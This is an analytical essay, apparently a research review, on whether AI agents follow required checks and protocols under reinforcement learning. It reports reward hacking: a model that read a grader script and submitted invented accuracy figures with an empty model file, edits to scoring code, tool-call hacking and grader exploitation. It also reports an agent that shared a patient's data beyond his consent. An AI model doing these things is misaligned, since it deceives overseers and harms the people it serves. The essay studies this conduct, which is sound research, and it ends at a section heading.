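Microsoft has proposed the procedure view as a general rule for its own models. Microsoft AI opened its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* to public consultation in September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it also forbids models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

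In the circuit example, suppose the agent has used its ten calls and none of its validated designs reaches 70. Under a rule like Microsoft's, it should report that it found no suitable design rather than simulate unchecked designs in the hope that one is both good and valid.

A rule without exceptions doesn't rely on the agent to judge when a check is needed, which is an advantage however any one run turns out. If an agent may skip a check whenever it expects a good result, an agent that misjudges a case will skip the check when it is most needed. The drawback is that the agent must also follow bad protocols, such as the one that produced oversized patches, unless a person changes them. Microsoft's draft code of conduct is not evidence of how well such a rule works, because the company had not yet used it in training. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety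 concerns mount*, reports that the company wants the code to guide development from 2027.

Ordinary benchmarks would give an agent no credit for stopping instead of delivering a faulty result. Prifti and colleagues point out that an automatic grader counts both equally as failures. The agent also loses a point each time it stops on a task it would have got right. But the difference between a stopped task and a faulty result may be large for the person who would have received the result.

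### Working out what a check is worth

Both views can be right about different checks, and a simple calculation shows why. Let $q$ be the chance that a case contains a fault, $L$ the loss if the fault gets through, and $c$ the cost of checking. A check that catches every fault and raises no false alarms is worth making when

$$qL > c$$

Suppose one refund request in 1,000 comes from an impostor, refunding an impostor costs the shop $400, and an identity check costs $0.10. The check prevents an average loss of $0.40 per request, so it is worth making even though 999 of 1,000 checks find nothing.

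Real checks make mistakes. If a check catches a share $s$ of faults and wrongly flags a share $f$ of good cases, and each false alarm costs $h$, the condition becomes

$$qsL > c + (1-q)fh$$

Suppose the identity check catches 90% of impostors and wrongly stops 1% of genuine customers, and each wrongful stop costs $5. The check then prevents $0.36 of loss per request and costs about $0.15. If it wrongly stopped 10% of genuine customers, it would cost about $0.60, more than the loss it prevents. When faults are rare, almost every case checked has no fault, so the false-alarm rate can matter more than the price of the check.

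Extra checks also bring less benefit than the first. Prifti and colleagues illustrate their theory with an agent that introduces a fault in 10% of cases and checkers that each miss 20% of faults. A single checker lets faults through in 2.0% of cases. Three checkers would let them through in only 0.08% of cases if their mistakes were independent, but checkers built on similar models miss some of the same faults. With the overlap Prifti and colleagues assume, the figure is 0.66%. If false alarms are ignored, the first checker is worth using when a fault costs more than 12.5 times as much as a check. Adding the other two is worthwhile only when a fault costs more than about 150 times as much as a check.

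The software around a check can add very little time. Prifti and colleagues found that their engine's approvals, logging and saved records added 33.3 milliseconds per task, or about 1% of a three-second model call. That figure excludes the checkers' own model calls, which would usually take far longer.

If an agent's reward subtracts $c$ for the check but omits the loss, the agent gains $c$ each time it skips, however large $qL$ is. In the refund example, the reward might be 1 for a completed refund, minus a small amount for each tool call. If every customer in training is genuine, a run without the identity check always gets a slightly higher reward than the same run with it, and GRPO will reinforce the shorter run.

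Testing might not reveal the problem. A test of 100 refund requests has about a 90% chance of including no impostors, so an agent that never checked anyone would probably have a perfect record. Adding the loss to the reward helps only if training includes enough impostors for the agent to incur it. Even then, the agent may drop useful checks, as Murphy and Saenz's clinical agent did. A large enough penalty for skipping the check can make up for a loss that is missing from training.

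The calculation also shows a flaw in the circuit example's protocol. Simulating an invalid design only wastes one call. The serious loss comes only if the agent submits an invalid design and the customer tries to manufacture it. A better rule would require validation before submission. The agent could then simulate nine designs and use its last call to validate the best one. In the direct run, the best of the first nine designs is c9, with a score of 78, so the check would not lower the score in that run. To leave a spare check in case the best design failed, the agent could stop after eight simulations, with a best score of 74. Both scores are higher than the 71 achieved under the original protocol.

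This improvement is a stronger reason for the person who wrote the protocol to change it than for the agent to depart from it, since the agent may not know why the rule is there. For example, validation before simulation might protect a shared simulator from designs that crash it. A crash would harm other users but never appear in the agent's score.

### Which checks suit each view

The outcome view works best for checks against common faults that lower the score. A developer can run the same tasks with and without the check and keep it if the results improve, as Prifti and colleagues did with the patch inspection. The outcome view also suits checks on actions that the agent can easily undo or repeat, such as running a simulation that affects nobody else, because a mistake there wastes little more than the time it takes to try again.

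Experiments of this kind are much less useful for rare faults. If one request in 1,000 comes from an impostor, a developer would need about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The procedure view is the better guide for identity checks, medical checks before treatment, and other steps that come before an irreversible action. It is also better when people or software rely on the step itself. If software uses a progress tag to decide when to stop, or an auditor needs proof of approval, a good final result cannot replace the missing record.

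Whether an agent should have to read the source before answering a question about code depends on the code. For a well-known library, a developer can measure how often answers from memory are wrong and decide whether the reading is worth the time. That error rate would be misleading for private or obscure code, where models make more mistakes, so a developer should require the reading there even if tests on popular libraries show no benefit.

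## Whether reinforcement learning itself increases skipping

In Shen's study, outcome-only training raised the share of runs with a violation from 27.1% to 75.0%, but the tasks were built so that breaking a rule earned more reward. On other kinds of task, reinforcement learning has led some agents to stop making tool calls and left others checking their work as often as before. The result seems to depend mainly on whether the calls helped the agent earn reward.

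### Two DeepSeek models on the same tasks

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as building a data pipeline or tracing a fault through server logs. An agent can do every job honestly, but the workspace also offers shortcuts. One program recomputes the correct result, and another searches the log of the run for six kinds of exploit. The most common kind was sequence manipulation, at 31% of all exploits. It means reaching a later step without doing the earlier ones, and it includes skipping a required verification step. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission and worked out that the script never loaded the trained model. It then submitted invented accuracy figures and an empty model file.

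DeepSeek-R1-Zero used an exploit in 13.9% of runs and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6%. They share an architecture and the same initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The gap is too large to be chance, and it was at least 11.7 percentage points in each of the four task families.

This suggests that reinforcement learning increases exploits, but the two models differ in all their training after the initial stage. R1-Zero had none of V3's fine-tuning, so it may exploit more because it saw fewer examples of following instructions. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. It also can't show that reinforcement learning weakens a habit of checking, because R1-Zero never learned one from demonstrations. The 13.9% includes other exploits, such as editing the scoring code, so the rate of skipped checks must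 be lower.

Models from other companies show a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o used exploits in 0.9% of runs, while four OpenAI models trained more heavily with reinforcement learning did so in 6.8% to 11.8%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, although their training also included reinforcement learning. Other parts of training can apparently offset any effect reinforcement learning has on an agent's habits.

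### Harder tasks and a hardened environment

The benchmark also has harder versions of its tasks, with more data, tighter limits and the same shortcuts. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls on these, up from 12 on the standard versions. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, which is very unlikely to be chance, although the individual rises for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0% to 1.8%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0% to 1.2%) could be. R1-Zero went from 13.9% to 22.3%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 0.6% to 3.9%, so difficulty increases exploits even in a model trained mostly on demonstrations.

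Exploits also became much more common when the agent had to complete a chain of five steps instead of four. The fifth step is the first that the grader tests on hidden data, so the agent can't confirm that its work is right. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive at that point.

When Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring code and explicitly verified each step, among other changes to the environment, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%. Task success barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). The models were the same in both conditions, so the reduction came from the environment. A study of training therefore has to test the agent in the same environment before and after training.

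### An agent that kept checking its work

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Agent-R2*, using an office-work agent that reads files and produces documents such as reports and spreadsheets. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 3,000 demonstrations by Claude Opus 4.5 and then trained it with GRPO on 1,000 further tasks. The reward depended only on a judge's score for the finished document.

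| | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per task | 6.7 | 39.0 | 33.1 |
| Computation steps per task | not given | 11.9 | 7.3 |
| Share of steps spent reading, writing and checking | not given | 40% | 48% |
| Documents the agent re-checked after writing | 0.5% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Errors not fixed before the agent wrote the document | 55.0% | 16.0% | 11.0% |

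Reinforcement learning shortened the agent's runs by cutting computation. The rise in share from 40% to 48% is therefore weaker evidence of extra checking than it looks, because it came mostly from the drop in computation. The agent read its source files as often as before, at 3.4 steps per task, and its writing steps rose only from 2.3 to 2.7. The re-checking rate is more direct evidence. The agent learned to re-check from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning did not undo that. The rate rose by about 4 more points, but a rise that small could be chance.

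One likely reason the agent kept re-checking is that it raised the reward. The judge scored each document against about 15 specific criteria, so an uncorrected error lowered the reward, while extra tool calls carried no penalty. No written protocol required the re-checking, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have kept doing a required check that never improved the document.

### When an outcome reward teaches checking

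Rewarding only results can even teach a model to check steps that don't affect the reward. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge solutions to mathematics problems. Each model wrote out its reasoning, marked each step of the solution as right or wrong, and gave a verdict on the final answer, but only the verdict affected the reward. After training on 3,200 solutions, one 4-billion-parameter model's score on a standard test of finding the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100.

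Fan and colleagues derive a condition for this. Let $D$ be whether the final answer is correct, $Y$ which steps are correct, $R$ what the model has taken in before it starts reasoning, $Z$ its written reasoning, and $P_e$ the share of its verdicts that are wrong. Then

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about the steps. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is how uncertain the outcome is before any reasoning, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty corresponding to the model's error rate, and $H(D \mid Y,R)$ is how uncertain the outcome would remain even if the input specified which steps were correct.

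Suppose half the solutions are correct, a first reading gives no clue which, and the steps fully determine the answer. The first term is then 1 bit and the last is 0. If the model gets 10% of its verdicts wrong, the middle term subtracts 0.47 bits, so its reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. Now suppose a first reading already predicts the outcome with 95% accuracy. The first term drops to 0.29 bits, and an error rate of 5% cancels it, so the model can earn its reward without examining any steps.

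The same reasoning applies by analogy to a validation step, although the models that Fan and colleagues trained had no task except finding errors. The agent can't do well for long without validating if a quarter of its circuit designs are invalid and the customer rejects invalid designs. But if nearly every design is valid, validation hardly affects the result, so an outcome reward provides little training signal about whether to validate.

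Their results also suggest that the effect is weaker for agents. On records of agents using tools, training improved the models' ability to find the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent's run may fail because of an action it never took, which leaves no wrong step to find, and a skipped check is a failure of this kind.

The same reward can also make checking worse. During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts improved quickly, but its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think the model had learned a shortcut for telling whether a solution was wrong without locating the error.

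### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

*PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a demonstrated habit before and after reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned three copies of a model that answers questions about images and can use tools to zoom in or run code. Each demonstration that used tools contained one call for the first copy, two or three for the second, and at least four for the third. All three copies then had the same GRPO training, which rewarded only correct answers.

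| Calls per demonstration | Runs using a tool: fine-tuned → after GRPO | Accuracy: fine-tuned → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% → 75.0% | 59.3% → 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5% → 20.8% | 47.4% → 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | 43.5% → 66.2% |

The three copies finished with nearly the same accuracy, but one used tools in three-quarters of its runs and another almost never. To explain this, Hu and colleagues analyse a simplified version of the training. For a given question, let $u$ be the share of runs that use a tool, $S_{\text{tool}}$ the success rate of those runs, and $S_{\text{none}}$ the success rate of the rest. As training proceeds,

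$$\frac{du}{dt} = u(1-u)\,(S_{\text{tool}} - S_{\text{none}})$$

Reinforcement learning increases tool use if runs with tools succeed more often than runs without them, and reduces it if they succeed less often. This fits the table well, since reinforcement learning removed calls that were lowering accuracy. After fine-tuning, taking the tools away raised accuracy by 20.1 points for the copy trained on the longest demonstrations and by only 0.3 points for the copy trained on the shortest.

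The quality of the demonstrations may explain why the calls did harm. Demonstrations with one call averaged 623 tokens of reasoning before it, while those with four or more averaged 161 before each call. Hu and colleagues retrained the third copy on the demonstrations with the most reasoning per call. In the stricter of two versions, accuracy after GRPO improved on all five benchmarks, without a consistent rise in tool use.

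If $u$ is instead the share of runs that validate, the equation predicts that reinforcement learning reduces validation when runs that skip it do better, as in the circuit example, and increases it when they do worse. If validation makes no difference to the result, the equation predicts no change. Real training is noisier, and updates from one question affect behaviour on others, so a harmless check could still disappear.

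In other experiments, agents quickly stopped calling tools. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) took an agent that had already learned to zoom in on images and trained it further on questions about spatial relationships. Within 80 training steps, the share of runs that used the zoom fell from about 20% to about 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. Running out of turns did not count as a failure, so a penalty for doing so cannot explain the drop. An agent trained without the zoom reached 58.1%, so having the tool made little difference to accuracy. In *ParaVT* (2026), an agent that answers questions about videos went from 2.5 tool calls per run to none by the seventh step of GRPO. A penalty for skipping the tools preserved the calls.

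These tools were optional, so the agents broke no rule when they stopped using them. A written protocol might slow the decline in tool use, but Shen's results show that a protocol would not always prevent it.

Reinforcement learning can also increase checking when the agent is rewarded for it directly, as it did for the model that Elkoussy and Perez trained. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for reading a record before changing it and for verifying the change afterwards. The trained agents did read before writing, although the team tested them only on the 6 to 12 prompts per task used in training. The effect of such a reward depends on its conditions, and *FaithEyes* (2026) reports that an agent ended up avoiding tools altogether when its reward for good tool calls depended on a correct final answer.

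### The term that holds a model near its starting point

Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for materials science, uses it to keep the model from losing its language ability or its required output format. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities that the trained model $\pi$ gives to different outputs have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then maximises

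$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each run by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If skipping a check earns $\Delta$ more reward, then

$$\text{odds of skipping after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

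Suppose a fine-tuned agent skips validation in 1% of runs and gains 0.20 in reward by skipping. The best policy skips in about 7% of runs with $\beta = 0.1$, about 36% with $\beta = 0.05$, and practically all with $\beta = 0.01$. The KL term can preserve a demonstrated protocol only if it is strong compared with the gain from skipping. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so these exact figures don't apply to it.

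If $\beta$ is zero, the objective no longer refers to the demonstrations. The agent still starts out following the protocol, and GRPO limits how far each update can move it, but many small updates can add up. *Learning to Present* (2026) set $\beta$ to zero when training an agent to make slides. This worked for 200 steps, but over 1,000 steps the model drifted until its outputs lost their variety.

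Experiments on the strength of the KL term have had mixed results. *Where to Look* (2026) trained an agent that moves through a scene to reach a given viewpoint. Its success rate was 24.8% after fine-tuning, 15.0% after GRPO with $\beta = 0.05$, and 9.4% with $\beta = 0.01$. The weaker setting also made it worse at deciding when to stop. A stronger KL term therefore helped, but the agent still lost much of what it had learned from fine-tuning. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), the term had no noticeable effect on the training of a multi-turn agent. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without it when reward came only at the end of a task. However, those models had no behaviour learned from demonstrations to preserve, and the KL term kept them close to their own recent behaviour.

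None of these results is about compliance with a protocol. The office-work agent kept its checks when trained with a KL term, and the agent that stopped zooming was trained without one, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the KL term. A KL term would also preserve bad habits, including any skipped checks in the demonstrations.

### Agents that make the call and ignore the result

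An agent can also make every required call and ignore the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this "tool-call hacking" and study it in agents that research questions using search tools. Such agents usually earn reward for correctly formatted calls and correct answers, and neither requires using the retrieved information.

Ma and colleagues retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools. Afterwards, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and 3.2% opened a page to read it. This shows that the agent used its tools poorly, but not that it ignored its search results. In a more direct test, they replaced the text of a tool's result with the single word "content". In the example they print, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then moved on to the next point. They describe this behaviour as consistent but don't report how often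 it occurred.

Their remedy makes the agent state after each result whether it was helpful and cite the passages it relied on. During training, a program sometimes replaces a cited passage with irrelevant text and measures the change in the probability that the agent calls the result helpful. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns the agent a reward of 0.6, and no change earns nothing. Other parts of the reward check that the citations are valid and support the answer. The agent trained this way marked the "content" result as unhelpful and tried another tool. On HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining several facts, a judge gave it 67.2 points and DeepResearcher 61.7 with the same tools.

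Rewarding or penalising tool calls without looking at how the agent uses them makes this problem more likely. One reward that Vissa and colleagues wrote gave 0.25 for every tool call, up to a maximum of 1, and a model with no training on the task received the maximum in a run where it called the same tool nine times. In the circuit example, an agent could validate every design and then simulate the ones that failed. This would break the rule that a design must *pass* validation, but not a rule that only required the call. An evaluator could also test for this by returning a false "fail" for a good design and checking whether the agent still simulates it.

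*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that reinforcement learning taught agents to choose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt. The effect largely disappeared when the cue matched the task in fewer than about 80% of training examples. An agent that learned to validate in response to such a cue might appear fully compliant until someone reworded its instructions.

### An experiment that would settle the question

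The experiment would start by fine-tuning one model on demonstrations until it reliably followed a written protocol. Copies of that model would then go through outcome-only reinforcement learning on versions of the same task that differ in how useful the check is. For the circuit task, the versions and predictions would be as follows.

| Value of validation | How to arrange it | If only the incentive matters | If reinforcement learning itself erodes checks |
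|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the result | Many designs are invalid, and invalid designs earn nothing | Compliance holds or rises | Compliance rises less, or falls |
| Makes no difference | All designs are valid, and checks have their own budget | Compliance stays the same | Compliance falls |
| Lowers the result | All designs are valid, and checks use up simulations | Compliance falls | Compliance falls |

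The middle row is decisive because the agent there gains nothing by skipping. Another set of copies should receive random rewards, to show how far compliance drifts when training favours no particular behaviour. Every condition should run with and without the KL term. The experimenter would measure compliance on the same unseen tasks throughout training, and have validation return false "fail" results to test whether the agent still acts on them.

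Existing studies each supply part of this design. Hu and colleagues tracked what happened during reinforcement learning to a habit learned from demonstrations, but their tools were optional and they did not control whether a call was useful. Shen controlled what the agent gained by breaking a written rule, but his models had not been trained on demonstrations of compliance, so they had no such training to forget. Five training runs per condition, or 40 in total, would be enough to distinguish a large effect from chance. Hu and colleagues used two GPUs per run, so a university laboratory could afford the experiment.

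## Whether larger models follow protocols better

The compiler agents that Pan, Lin and colleagues trained followed their protocol 83% of the time with 1.5 billion parameters, 46% with 3 billion and 97% with 7 billion, so compliance doesn't consistently rise or fall with size. "Following protocols better" can also mean several things. A larger model might break rules less often across all its runs. More of its successes might break a rule, because it succeeds on tasks that smaller models fail. The same training might also increase violations more in a larger model than in a smaller one.

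A larger model can break rules less often overall than a smaller one but break them in a larger share of its successful runs. Suppose each model makes 100 runs. The small model breaks a rule in 60 runs and succeeds in 20, breaking a rule in 5 of those. The large model breaks a rule in 40 runs and succeeds in 80, breaking a rule in 28 of those. The non-compliant share of successes is therefore 25% for the small model and 35% for the large one.

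### Rules broken across all runs

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, compared five sizes of Qwen3 model on one small file-management task. The agent had to move every unlocked log file to an archive and never touch a locked one. The first message listed the state of every lock. During the run, a background job switched locks on or off, and each change produced a notice that named the file but not the lock's new state. The agent had to work out the new state from the history or use a turn to check it. Mouseli and Moayedi counted how often the agent's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. They ran each model both with and without written reasoning before every command.

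| Parameters | Drop in violation rate with reasoning (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 26.4 | 10.2 to 42.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 15.7 | 7.8 to 24.0 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 | 15.4 to 25.3 |
| 8 billion | 20.5 | 17.0 to 24.1 |
| 14 billion | 11.5 | 7.8 to 15.3 |

Without reasoning, the rate at which the models broke the rule fell gradually as they got larger. With reasoning, it fell sharply between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. But reasoning made more difference than size over much of this range. The 8-billion-parameter model broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts without reasoning and 2.3% with it. Reasoning lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's rate by 11.5 percentage points, so its rate without reasoning must have been at least 11.5%, five times the 8-billion-parameter model's rate with reasoning.

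The agent gained nothing from these violations because the software blocked any attempt to move a locked file. The results are therefore evidence about competence, but little evidence about how agents respond to incentives. They also show that more checking does not always mean better compliance. Without reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model checked locks about three times per run, roughly twice as often as it did with reasoning, but still broke the rule far more often, so counting checks alone would have ranked the two versions in the wrong order.

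Roig (2025) read 900 traces by hand for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* and was more sceptical about the benefit of size. The traces came from Granite 4 Small (32 billion parameters), Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) and DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion) working with files, spreadsheets and databases. The models often acted before checking, for example by guessing a database's structure instead of inspecting it. On some tasks, Llama did only slightly better than Granite despite having more than 12 times as many parameters. Roig attributes DeepSeek V3.1's reliability mainly to reinforcement learning, because the earlier DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture and scored lower.

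This evidence against an effect of size is weaker than it looks, because the three models' overall scores rank in the same order as their sizes. Llama also uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so the total overstates the difference in size, and the benchmark graded only outcomes. Comparing the two DeepSeek models is more informative because they are the same size, and the comparison suggests that later training can change reliability a great deal. Whether such training improves or reduces reliability is less certain. In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, used far more exploits than V3.

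*AMIGO* (Wang and Mahjoubfar, 2026) measures compliance more directly, using a game in which a model could ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find the dress a user had chosen from a gallery of similar ones. The protocol banned questions about obvious features such as colour, and banned going through the values of one feature in turn. An invalid question used up a turn and got no answer. The table gives the share of invalid questions as a range over five levels of similarity between the dresses.

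| Model | Parameters | Invalid questions |
|---|---|---|
| Step3-VL | 10 billion | 15% to 25% |
| Gemma4 | 12 billion | 42% to 54% |
| Gemma4 | 31 billion | 10% to 13% |
| Qwen3-VL | 235 billion | 20% to 47% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 31% to 37% |

Within the Gemma family, the larger model complied much better, but across families, the 397-billion-parameter model asked more invalid questions at every level than the 10-billion-parameter Step3-VL. Reasoning may explain some of this difference, because Step3-VL was the only model in the table that reasoned before replying. However, it often started asking or guessing before the user had finished uploading the pictures.

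Models of almost equal size can also differ greatly in how well they follow a protocol. In an extra test on the most similar dresses, Muse-Glimmer-30B guessed correctly in 28.0% of games and Gemma4-31B in 25.0%, but the premature-output rate was 77.6% for Muse-Glimmer and 0% for Gemma.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models, and compliance rose with size among the four whose names give their sizes. Together, these results suggest that a larger model usually breaks fewer rules than a smaller one from the same family, at least when the rules are hard to keep track of. Size predicts compliance poorly when the models also differ in their training or in whether they reason before acting.

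### Successes that break a rule

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases, each based on a real one, in which an agent helps a patient get care, such as a new walker. The agent had to get permission before sharing the patient's records or acting on the patient's behalf, and had to confirm facts with a proper source before using them. Each case also had its own list of forbidden actions. A program checked every action as the agent took it.

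The models made 1,974 runs and reached all the required outcomes in 921. Of those 921 runs, 254 (28%) broke a rule. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Completed | Completed within the rules | Share of completions that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 48.9% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% | 40% |
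| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3% | 49.6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.0% | 36.9% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 29.1% | 14.2% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 6.4% | 53% |

Vasudevan and colleagues do not give the models' sizes, so this section uses completion rate as a proxy for capability. Models that completed more cases did not generally break rules in a larger share of their completions. The four models that completed the fewest cases broke a rule in 49 of their 110 completions (45%), while the other ten did so in 205 of 811 (25%). Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, but 36% of its completions broke a rule, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The three versions of GPT-5.6 ranged in cost from $0.20 to $3.05 per case, but each broke a rule in between 14% and 18% of its completions.

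A capable model can also have a higher share of completions that break a rule simply because it completes harder cases. Across all the models, 11% of completions broke a rule on light cases, 24% on standard cases and 45% on hard ones. Suppose two models have these same rates on light and hard cases. If one completes 20 light cases and 5 hard ones, about 18% of its completions break a rule. If the other completes 25 light cases and 50 hard ones, about 34% do.

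The published figures show that this does not explain the whole gap between Opus 5 and Terra. Each model made 72 runs on light and standard cases and 69 on hard ones. Opus 5 completed 115 runs, so at least 43 of its completions were on hard cases. Only 20 of its hard runs succeeded within the rules, so at least 53% of its hard completions broke a rule. Terra completed 18 hard runs within the rules and had only 11 non-compliant completions across all levels, so at most 38% of its hard completions broke a rule. Opus 5 therefore completed at least 14 more hard runs than Terra, but only two more within the rules. These counts come from three runs on each of 23 hard cases, and models tended to repeat the same violation in the same case, so the exact gap is uncertain.

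Opus 5 probably did not get its extra completions by taking shortcuts. Across all the models, completed runs that broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that did not. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same case, the non-compliant run was shorter in only 33% of 75 pairs.

In one of these runs, Opus 5 was helping a patient get a mobility scooter. It asked for permission to contact the patient's primary care office, and the patient agreed. It then ticked a box on the consent form saying the patient had reviewed how to withdraw consent, which it had never discussed with him. Later it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, citing his earlier consent, which covered only the primary care office. Asking for the missing consent would have taken little effort, so this looks more like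 a failure to track what the patient had agreed to than an attempt to save work.

Reducing reasoning lowered compliance much more than completion. When Muse Spark 1.2 used minimal reasoning, its completion rate fell from 52.5% to 44.0%, but the share of runs it completed within the rules fell from 44.0% to 17.0%. The share of its completions that broke a rule rose from 16% to 61%, a larger change than the gap between any two models in the table. An evaluator who compares a large model on a low reasoning setting with a small model on a high one could easily mistake the effect of the setting for an effect of size.

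The dress game allows a similar comparison within one model family. Its protocol tells the model not to guess until the answers have narrowed the gallery to one picture. Gemma4-31B made almost five times as many correct guesses as Gemma4-12B and asked far fewer invalid questions, but about 40% of each model's correct guesses lacked enough evidence to single out the right dress. Wang and Mahjoubfar judged the evidence using each model's own reading of the pictures, so the match between the two percentages is only approximate. Still, the larger model followed the rules for questions much better without visibly increasing the share of correct guesses that had enough evidence.

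### Optimisation quality and protocol reliability in a laboratory system

Most of these tasks end in success or failure, but the circuit example has a score that an agent can keep improving. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) scored optimisation quality and protocol reliability separately for a system that runs laboratory experiments. The system uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. One language model writes the optimisation program, and another starts and monitors it.

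Möller and colleagues tried eight models as the program writer, running each three times on each of two test problems. One problem was to find the highest point of a mathematical function with many false peaks. The other was to find the conditions that gave the best yield in a table of 1,728 measured chemical reactions. The protocol required exactly 60 evaluations, including any used for testing and debugging, and required the two language models to keep to their separate jobs. Of the 48 runs, 40 passed, seven broke the 60-evaluation rule, and one broke the division of work.

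| Program writer | Runs on budget (of 6) | Function score (maximum 1) | Reaction yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 0.770 | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 0.422 | 96.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 6 | 0.363 | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6 | 0.397 | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 0.772 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 5 | 0.731 | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 0.566 | 73.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3 | 0.690 | 89.2% |

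Three of the four models that always kept to the budget had the lowest scores on the function. Opus 5 did far better than Sonnet 5 but missed the budget in one of its six runs. That one miss is too little evidence to show that better optimisers are less reliable, and GPT-5.4 did well on both measures. Möller and colleagues warn that they developed the system with GPT-5.4 in this role, so the system's instructions may suit that model best. The averages leave out every run that missed the budget, so Nemotron's yield comes from a single run.

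Full compliance did not guarantee good results either. In a separate test, Möller and colleagues compared four designs of the system, all using GPT-5.4. All 24 runs complied with the protocol, but the average function score ranged from 0.319 to 0.770.

The study does not report the sizes of its models, which had no training for this task. The compiler agents are a closer match to the circuit example because their sizes are known, they were trained by reinforcement learning, and they have scores for both protocol compliance and optimisation. But there is only one result at each size, so it is hard to tell whether size or chance variation in training caused the dip in compliance at 3 billion parameters, where the agent sometimes skipped the evaluation tool.

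### The same training at different sizes

Comparing finished models cannot show whether training affects larger models differently, because the models may have differed before training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak grader, checked each answer against a list of criteria and gave credit for those it judged the answer to meet, which determined the reward.

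A panel of three stronger models then reviewed the grader's decisions. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of a model's newly credited criteria that all three rejected. For example, the grader might have given credit for an answer that mentioned only one of the two things a criterion required. The rejected share started near 39% at every model size and rose by about 25 percentage points over training.

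The larger models improved more by the panel's standards, but they still learned to exploit the grader, though not noticeably faster than the smaller models. The quality of the grader mattered much more than model size. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with a grader that agreed with the panel about 92% of the time, the share of wrongly credited gains stayed between 15% and 21%.

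This result is only indirect evidence about skipped checks. The models wrote answers without calling tools, and an answer can earn undeserved credit without breaking any instruction. Each size also had only one training run, so a moderate effect of size could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that mainly small models exploit rewards.

### Why a more capable model may skip more checks or fewer

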